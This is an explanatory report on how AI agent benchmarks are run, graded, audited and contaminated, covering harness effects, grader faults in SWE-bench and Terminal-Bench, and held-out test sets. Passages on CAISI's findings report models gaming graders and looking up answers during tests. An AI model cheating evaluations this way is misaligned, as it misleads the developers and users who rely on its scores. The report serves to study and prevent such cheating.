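In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it used Harbor to run GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and, after fixing several issues in the software, reproduced the figures OpenAI had reported. The match is more convincing because the center had no part in producing the original scores.

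Liu and colleagues say that their study also supplied head-to-head results missing from the public record, and that these gave insights into agent design. The results are useful by themselves because developers tend to publish scores only for the benchmarks they choose, so a buyer comparing two agents may find no benchmark with scores for both. Insights into design are harder to get from finished agents, which may differ in both model and harness.

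### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The harness still matters for the strongest recent models. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of video games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features control what information stays available to a model during a long session, when it can't reread everything that has happened.

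The same model earned both scores on the same day, so progress in the model can't explain the 37-point gap. But OpenAI's features still needed a capable model to play the games. Running a weaker model in a comparable adapter would show how much of the gain depended on Astra.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% is more useful to a customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own features. The difference between Astra's 99.9% and another model's score in the Standard harness would not reflect ability alone.

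### Should every model use the same harness?

Benchmark developers disagree about which of these two tests to run. The developers of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark unrelated to the DeepSWE-preview model, fix the harness. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the benchmark as 113 problems in five programming languages. Every model runs in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), the developers say this harness does not artificially penalise any model. GPT-5.5 scored 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 54.2%.

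A shared harness removes one explanation for that gap, but it can still favor some models over others. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a 32-point gap between two models in one harness disappeared in another. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 scored higher in Codex CLI than in a harness that offered only a command line. Evaluators can test whether a shared harness is neutral by also running each model in its maker's harness and checking whether the models rank in the same order.

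Other leaderboards let developers use their own harness. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* lists the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as GPT-6 Astra in Codex (87.4%), Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code (83.8%) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (83.2%). Someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code needs this kind of result, because those are the products on sale.

It is less useful for working out how much the harness contributed. GPT-5.5 scored 10 points lower in Vals AI's test with Terminus 2, but that test used version 2.0 of the benchmark, and version 2.1 repaired 28 tasks. The difference may come from the harness, the repairs, the reasoning setting or all of them.

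A model can also cost less to run in its maker's own harness. On a coding benchmark reported by Snorkel AI, Kimi K2.5 cost $0.33 in Kimi CLI and $1.07 in Claude Code, with reasoning effort set to high in both. Running every model in Claude Code would have made Kimi K2.5 look about three times as expensive as it needs to be.

The HAL team at first favored testing all models with one fixed harness. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, it says it had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, but that after the Opus 4.5 result it was considering harnesses suited to particular models. It also worries about competition, because a company that makes both a model and a harness can train the model to work with that harness, and independent harness makers can't.

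Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the test is clear. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, which addresses the scientific question of what improves a model, from downstream evaluation, which helps someone choose a system for a job. Their example is NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels. Systems get all the questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the whole book reads it only once. Real readers ask one question at a time. Then, a system that looks up relevant passages is about as accurate as a model that reads the whole book, and costs less than a twentieth as much. On NovelQA, it costs half as much. The benchmark compares models fairly, but its cost results would mislead a company building a service for readers.

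*AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks, accepts different kinds of agent and labels each one by whether its code and model weights are open and by whether it used only the standard tools. It also marks which agents are on the cost-accuracy frontier. Readers who want to compare models can look at just the agents that used only the standard tools, while buyers can consider all of them.

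Labels are especially useful because many published tables mix methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) compares an agentic model small enough to run on a user's own device with rivals including Qwen3.6-27B. For SWE-bench Verified, the table lists the Qwen developers' own score beside Muse Glimmer results averaged over four runs. For SWE-bench Pro, it omits the Qwen developers' score because that score came from a revised set of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results come from a third party, Artificial Analysis, which used Terminus 2 as the harness. The report is unusually open about these differences, but a reader who copies only a row of numbers loses the explanation.

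A claim about models should therefore rest on tests in at least two harnesses, one shared and one from each model's maker, with the cost of each reported. If the models rank in the same order in both, the harness is unlikely to explain the ranking. If the order changes, as it did on CORE-Bench, neither model is better in general. Testing in two harnesses roughly doubles the cost, which is an obstacle for small research groups, but they could test fewer models or use a cheaper benchmark.

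### Reliability across repeated runs

Chance affects the results even when a comparison holds everything fixed. Princeton University has stopped adding new models to HAL so that it can concentrate on measuring reliability. The leaderboard's best results therefore come from 2025 models and are little guide to how current models perform.

The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that consistency stayed low while accuracy rose, uses twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

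C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task that an agent always solves contributes 1, and so does one it never solves. Four successes in five contribute (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails everything is perfectly consistent by this measure, so C is informative only beside the accuracy.

Estimating C from five attempts per task also makes unreliable agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. If an agent's success on every task were a coin toss, its true C would be 0, but its measured C would average 0.2. The error is smaller for more consistent agents, so it narrows the measured differences between models.

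Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by how much accuracy remains after a change that shouldn't matter. They rephrase a request, rename or reorder database fields, or make tools fail. They use the Brier formula to score predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Their overall figure averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights, and it improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. They report safety separately because a rare but disastrous action would barely affect an average.

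Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured how large chance is beside the choices a user makes. Their agent had to find and operate specialist models that other scientists had trained, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied five things:

- the information the agent received, from nothing extra to a full recipe for the task
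- whether it reasoned before acting, and whether it kept that reasoning
- how strongly the prompt asked it to verify its answer
- the time limit, from 5 to 20 minutes
- the size of the language model, with three models from the Qwen3.5 family

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. With four tasks and 18,240 traces, there are about ten rollouts for each combination. On the three tasks where the specialist model is better than the language model alone, the score is

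G = (S − B)/(R − B)

where S is the agent's result, B is that of the language model alone and R is that of the specialist model. If the language model alone gets 0.2, the specialist gets 0.8 and the agent gets 0.65, the agent has closed 75% of the gap. On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, the specialist is the weaker of the two, and a good agent should ignore it.

Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so a researcher who ran each configuration once would often mistake luck for a better design. Of the five choices, information had the largest effect, ahead of time and model size, and it also reduced costs. More time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

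The order of these effects depends on how widely the team varied each factor. A full recipe helps a lot, while the three models come from one family and the longest time limit was only 20 minutes. The choice of model could easily have the largest effect in a comparison between a very weak model and a very strong one. The 54% figure could also change with different tasks or models.

Wiedmann and colleagues also tested the link between checking and success that HAL's traces had suggested. Asking the agent to verify its answer, even telling it not to submit until it was convinced, had little effect on how much it verified. Giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. Developers who want an agent to check its work should probably build the check into the harness, because an instruction in the prompt may have almost no effect.

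## Audits of tasks and graders

Repeating a run averages out luck, but not errors a grader makes every time. To find those errors, auditors read the tasks, study what agents did, and run graders on work they already know to be right or wrong. They have found faults in a quarter to a third of the tasks in several well-known agent benchmarks.

### Accepting failures and rejecting successes

A grader can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one. Suppose an agent truly completes a share t of its tasks, while the grader accepts a share a of the failures and rejects a share r of the successes. The reported success rate is

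t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

If an agent succeeds half the time, and the grader accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. This is only 5 points below the true rate because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, but 15 of every 100 verdicts are wrong.

The errors also push scores closer together. At these rates, an agent that solved everything would score 80% and one that solved nothing would score 10%, so a true gap of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 7. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many tasks. The errors raise the scores of agents with a true success rate below 33% and lower the scores of stronger agents.

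The formula assumes that the grader treats every agent alike. But a test that requires one function name penalises agents that tend to choose another, so grading errors can also change how agents rank.

It isn't always clear whether a grader's verdict is an error. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic regards this as a success that was wrongly graded as a failure. An airline that wanted its staff to apply the policy as intended might agree that it was a failure.

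### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known faults into a list of checks for developers. They drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of errors and their own experience. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items in three parts:

- **Tasks.** An agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark tests. Developers should specify software versions, clear away files from earlier runs, keep agents away from the answers, and run a reference solution to show that each task is possible.
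- **Graders.** A pass should mean that the agent did the task. If a grader searches a reply for a phrase, it should notice the word "not" and should reject a reply that lists every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, developers should measure how well it agrees with people.
- **Reporting.** Developers should publish the data and code, state which ability they intend to measure, give the statistical uncertainty and estimate how much any known faults change the scores.

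Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their graders, and all ten fell short on reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure how much the faults affected scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
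|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On deliberately impossible requests, doing nothing counts as success | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could reach the tests that graded them | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Random tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a language-model grader that nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
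| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing would score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some tasks are marked correct if the database is unchanged. An agent that understands why it can't change a non-refundable ticket also leaves the database alone, and it deserves the credit. The flaw can therefore inflate the score of an agent that understands nothing by up to 38 points, but it inflates a competent agent's score by much less. The KernelBench figure is more worrying for readers of published results because it comes from re-examining code that AI systems had actually written.

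The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of its graders counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, even if the database had not executed it. This mistake inflated scores for that kind of attack by 32.5 points.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that most of ten popular agent benchmarks could give near-perfect scores to a system that had solved no tasks.

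A checklist can show that developers took a precaution, but not that it worked. UIUC Kang Lab, which maintains the checklist, gives SWE-bench Verified full marks for its tasks and half marks for its grading. Experts reviewed every task before release, but OpenAI later found that many task descriptions omit things the tests require.

### SWE-bench Verified from both sides

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

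The auditors picked 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

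One problem asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before the tests start. Another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had failed them. Models often fail problems whose tests reject correct work, so this selection concentrated the faults OpenAI was looking for. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. That is a minimum, because the auditors did not examine the other 362 problems. Those are unlikely to have impossibly strict tests, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could easily have tests that are too lenient.

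OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. It probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. Such exposure makes strict tests even less fair, because a model that has memorized the required function name can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail.

Other researchers have checked whether solutions that passed were correct. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the program that reads the test results. This exposed 169 patches (proposed code changes) that had wrongly passed, and changed 11 of 45 positions on the leaderboard. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote stricter tests for half of the benchmark's 500 problems, partly by creating plausible but wrong patches and looking for tests that would catch them. These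 tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that stricter tests can also create new errors. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches were written differently from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the program. A test based too closely on the original fix would reject some of these. The leading agent's true score may therefore be above 62.2%.

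Checking only failed attempts for grading errors can raise a score but never lower it, and checking only passes has the opposite effect. To estimate the true rate, auditors have to check random samples of both passes and failures. In the earlier example, with a reported rate of 45%, they would find that about 11% of the passes were undeserved and 18% of the failures were actually successes. The corrected rate is 0.45 × 0.89 + 0.55 × 0.18, which gives the true rate of 50%. The results of OpenAI's audit and *SWE-ABS* can't simply be combined in this way, because they cover different agents and samples.

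### SWE-bench Pro and the auditor's own interests

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

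An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

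The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The task description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The 30% describes the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% in February, but it is still uncertain because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to call a task broken. Including some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which ones they were, would have tested for both problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a small check of this kind on another set of coding tasks. Two people who didn't know the audit's verdicts examined 30 items that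 the audit had not flagged. One found three that required something neither the task nor the code had determined, and the other found one.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents called broken and at least 105 that the engineers did. Some tests are too lenient. In other cases the model may have guessed a hidden requirement, remembered the original fix or found it in the project's history.

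OpenAI sells coding agents, so it had an interest in the result of both audits. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in a ranking by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI would therefore benefit if people stopped trusting that benchmark. However, it was criticising one benchmark it had built and another it had recommended, and its published examples from SWE-bench Verified are easy to check. An unreviewed forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also provides weak evidence that the problem is real. It describes a separate audit of the full SWE-bench Pro set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

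Replacing a faulty benchmark may only introduce different errors. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of graders in six benchmarks, reports that the graders for 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks it covered gave full marks to the reference solution even after the auditors removed one piece of it. In Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Most of the faults that *Veritas* reports made graders too lenient, whereas OpenAI mostly found graders that were too strict. The auditors' methods probably explain much of this difference, since OpenAI started with tasks that a model had failed, while the *Veritas* team wrote flawed solutions to see if graders would accept them.

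### Language models as auditors

An audit like OpenAI's is expensive because it takes engineers' time, but language models can do a first pass cheaply. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models check 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15 in total. Each model read a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment description together and looked for contradictions.

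On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, this method found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers later confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a data file recorded at 1,000 measurements a second, while the reference solution used one recorded at 100. In another, the instruction asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader searched for drug names. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark, but such faults are easy to miss. Someone who already knows how to solve a task tends not to notice what its instructions leave out, and each file looks sensible when read alone.

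*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Its tool reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety, where graders often have to judge open-ended answers.

These figures include false alarms. When people checked 56 of the major faults the tool reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the reported major faults, the share of tasks with major faults would be closer to 19%. The tool also missed 7 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had identified independently. But it flagged both of the faulty tasks that OpenAI described in February, without access to OpenAI's post.

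Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These increases don't prove that the tasks were faulty, because removing any group of tasks that agents usually fail also raises the average. Evidence from repaired tasks is stronger.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One language-model agent gathered evidence about each task, another diagnosed faults and drafted repairs, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided which changes to accept. Buchanan also helped to build Terminal-Bench, so this was maintenance by people close to the benchmark.

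Some tasks had more than one fault. In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the grader didn't match. For example, one grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged. The instruction didn't include this requirement, so the repair added it. Twelve tasks broke after release because outside software or websites changed. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory or time.

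Buchanan and colleagues then tested 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved three places, although the overall order stayed much the same. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%. Some repairs made grading stricter, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy.

On average, an agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 scored about 64.5% on version 2.1. By that trend, the repairs would account for roughly half of the 10-point gap between GPT-5.5's scores in the Vals AI and Snorkel AI tests. This estimate is rough, because Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the trend predicts.

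A time limit can also make a capable agent fail. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. At the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the Terminus-2 harness, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Speed matters to many users, so a strict limit isn't necessarily a fault, but a low score under one is weak evidence that an agent can't do the work. Where a limit had been too tight, the maintainers raised it to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and grader needed, rather than tuning each limit individually.

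The agents' audit would not have been good enough without human review. The agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 (57.1%) were on the final list of 28 repairs, so they caught 71.4% of the tasks that needed fixing. These figures probably overstate the audit's accuracy, since its own findings helped to produce the list. In a fairer test on 34 random tasks from another collection, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the agents flagged. The reviewers also found faults the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

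### What benchmark developers can do

The first remedy is to isolate the grader. The agent's environment should contain neither the answers nor the tests, and the grader should run after the agent has finished, somewhere the agent can't change. This prevents an agent from interfering with its own score, but it doesn't fix errors in the answer key.

Traces make wrong answer keys and unclear instructions easier to find. Kapoor and colleagues used them to spot the conflicting instructions given to agents on AssistantBench. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks in which Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' tool found major faults was 8.5 percentage points higher when it could read traces as well as the task files. Developers can start with traces from easy tasks that strong agents fail and hard tasks that weak agents pass. They also need to read traces from some ordinary successes, since undeserved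 passes don't prompt complaints.

When developers correct a task, they should publish a new, numbered version of the benchmark with a record of every change, as Buchanan and colleagues recommend. Every score should be reported with the version number. Running several agents on the old and new versions, as was possible for Terminal-Bench, shows how much of an apparent gain came from the repairs.

New tests need checking too. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the researchers turned evidence against wrong patches into 493 extra tests. They kept a test only if the reference solution and every patch they had not labelled wrong passed it. This protects unusual but correct solutions, provided the labels are right. Two of the researchers checked 15 patches that the audit had labelled wrong, and one agreed with only 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

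People who neither built the benchmark nor sell the agents it ranks should audit it again from time to time. They could draw 100 tasks at random and judge some passed and failed attempts at each without seeing the grader's verdicts. If 30% of those tasks were faulty, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. A sample of that size is enough to tell whether a benchmark has a serious problem, and checking it takes far less work than having five engineers review hundreds of tasks. Benchmarks that depend on outside software need more than one audit because their tasks can break after release, as 12 of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench did.

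## Contamination, and the choice between open and secret tests

Even a perfect grader gives full marks to an agent that already has the answers. *Contamination* is any way a tested system gets a benchmark's tasks or answers other than by solving the tasks. Publishing a benchmark makes contamination easier. But auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because they could read the tasks, which outsiders can't do with a secret test. Benchmark developers therefore have to decide how much to hide and from whom.

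### How answers reach an agent

Contamination can happen in four ways:

- The training data contains the tasks or their solutions. Benchmarks built from public code carry this risk from the start, since the fixes were online before anyone wrote the benchmark.
- Developers train a model on close copies, such as an airline task from τ²-bench with a different passenger and flight.
- Developers adjust an agent again and again, keeping whatever raises its score on a public leaderboard. The agent then fits those tasks better than others like them, even if nobody has read an answer.
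- The agent finds the answer during the test, on the internet or in a file that somebody left in its environment.

No single check covers all four. For instance, removing every benchmark task from the training data doesn't stop the agent from searching for the answers later.

### Checking what a model has seen in training

A model can't have trained on a task created after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ended. Researchers can therefore check for memorisation by comparing its scores on older and newer tasks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover the findings of published papers, makes this comparison among tasks of similar difficulty. Memorisation should raise scores on the older papers, but on the hard tasks scores were higher on the newer ones. An agent built on o4-mini averaged 15.4 out of 100 on papers from before its cutoff and 24.8 on later ones, and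 one built on GPT-5 averaged 22.6 and 31.0.

The researchers see no strong sign of contamination, but they don't claim to have ruled it out, because cutoff dates are approximate and each group contained few tasks. The gaps of 8 to 9 points in the unexpected direction also show that other differences between the groups can matter enough to mask a contamination effect of the same size.

A *twin test* uses new tasks that resemble the public ones as closely as possible. A model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the twins, provided the twins are equally hard. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) extends τ²-bench with generated customer-service tasks that are meant to be difficult and to use the tools in more varied ways. Models that had almost reached the maximum on the original scored lower on the new tasks, but the drop isn't evidence of contamination because the new tasks may be harder.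 Running both sets on a model that finished training before τ²-bench came out would help, because memorisation couldn't explain any drop in its score.

Twin tests also need many tasks. If a model's true success rate is 75% on each of two 120-task sets, its two scores will differ by up to 11 percentage points by chance about 95% of the time. A twin test of that size would detect only severe contamination.

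Recall tests look for the memory itself. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) applies one to SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had already found signs of training exposure. Experts divide each bug report into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and show them to the model round by round. At the start, the model gets the task's identifier and a few pieces, but no access to the code, the correct fix or the tests. The researchers then sort the evidence into four grades:

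- no valid recall
- the names of the affected files or functions
- the logic of the repair
- actual lines of the fix, or details of the tests

A model that produces the exact lines after reading one vague sentence has almost certainly seen them. Naming the right file after reading most of the report is much weaker evidence, because a good programmer who knows the project could do the same. A recall test can also miss memorized material that its questions don't bring out, and it doesn't measure how much memorization raises the model's score.

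Another approach is to examine the agent's finished work. The coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) has newly written instructions, but its reference solutions come from existing public code. Passing solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had overlap scores between 0.08 and 0.16 with these reference solutions, far below what copying would produce. This is good evidence that the models didn't reproduce the code word for word, but a model could still remember how a repair worked and write it differently.

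Some developers remove tasks that their models appear to have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic reported in its Opus 4.7 release notes that it excluded SWE-bench problems showing signs of memorisation from its headline scores. This makes Anthropic's scores more believable but harder to compare with another company's, unless both exclude the same problems.

Benchmark developers can also prepare for contamination by adding a *marker string*, or canary, to every file. The marker is a long random code that appears nowhere else. Model developers can search their training data for it and delete any file that contains it, and testers can ask a finished model to complete it from its first few characters. Guessing 32 random characters is practically impossible, so a correct completion is close to proof that the model trained on a marked file. A failed completion is very weak evidence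 that the model never saw the task, because people who copy a task into a blog post seldom copy the marker, and a model can learn from a file without memorising every string in it.

Markers don't help against rewritten copies, which have to be found by comparing the tasks themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 tasks for training agents with 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench and two parts of τ²-bench. That makes nearly 5 million pairs, so the researchers combined automatic searches for identical passages and near-duplicates with an assessment of meaning. They left out reference answers, so the check wouldn't detect two differently worded tasks that share a solution. It also covers only their own training tasks, not the data the underlying model had already learned from. Outsiders can't run such a check unless the developer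 shares the training data.

A search for copied text can't detect repeated tuning, so the usual check is a second set of tasks whose scores the developer doesn't see. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) uses this design to study coding agents whose users press them to improve a visible score. It adapts 34 machine-learning tasks from the contest site Kaggle and splits the data for each into training, public and private parts. If an agent's public score rises while its private score doesn't change, it has improved only on the public part. The private part stops working as a check once developers see its scores and use them to choose between versions.

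Without a second set, even a near-perfect score is hard to interpret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the models, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games and could still have recognised a game from how it looked or behaved. The researchers therefore claim only that agents have saturated the public set.

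### Agents that find answers during the test

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents that search the web come across answers to the test they are taking. Most of their experiments ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect, on six sets of medical questions. They flagged search results from sites that host datasets or exam questions, measured how much of each question's wording appeared on the pages the agent opened, and had a language model judge whether a page gave away the answer. Checked against human labels on one set, the model found 83% of the leaks with no false alarms. On another set, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real.

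The agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after.

The leaks' effect on the final scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that they inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious site turned up. But those questions may have been harder, and the agent found only three leaked answers in the whole set. Leaving out those three questions lowers its score by 1.5 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the leaked questions lowers it by about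 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested commercial products on 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so finding answers online can't have added much. The Valyu agent found no leaked answers on MedQA, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that database. Restricting an agent's sources protects a test only if those sources exclude the material used to write the questions.

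Agents that can run code have other ways to find answers. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, searched past tests for cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended.

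CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how several language models read each trace, along with the intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 that the agent had cheated. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked those in which the cheating had worked.

On the security benchmark Cybench, models solved tasks by finding answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by reading a later, repaired version of the code in 0.1% of attempts. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, they gamed the grader in 4.8%. Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds because the models reviewing the attempts may have missed some cases.

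The averages also hide differences between models. According to details CAISI published in November 2025, o3 accounted for both SWE-bench cases, in 498 tasks, while four other models had none. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by looking up answers, and GPT-5 did so more often. If better agents are also better at finding answers, these rates probably understate the problem for 2026 models.

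Testers cannot review the traces of commercial research agents that, as Wang and colleagues note, return only a summary and a list of links. They can instead restrict agents' access to the internet. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the centre is moving its coding tests fully offline and will let agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites. Offline coding tests are less realistic, because working programmers look things up. For scientific tasks, *AstaBench* provides search tools that return only papers from before a fixed date (1 June 2025 for its paper-finding test), so agents can search the literature without finding later papers that reveal the answers. None of these restrictions affects what a model learned in training.

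### What secrecy costs

Anyone can read an open benchmark's tasks, report errors and rerun a disputed result. Openness also helps people catch contamination. After users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could see future versions of the code in a project's history, others checked published traces to assess the effect on the leaderboard. The benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on internet access, and CAISI learned from other testers' traces that it had been allowing access while they had not.

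A held-out test is harder to train or tune on, but its users have to trust the people who run it. If a quarter of the tasks are faulty, as in several open benchmarks, only the owners can find out, and they may have little reason to announce it. A developer who suspects the grader rejected a correct answer can't check.

Secret tasks may also be less new to a model than they seem. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles usually show those numbers in those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had apparently trained on a lot of public ARC material. ARC Prize concludes that a model can now overfit to private tasks it has never seen if they are too similar to the public ones, although it can't say how many points this adds.

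### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize divides its tasks by who can see them. For ARC-AGI-2, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one public, one semi-private and one private.

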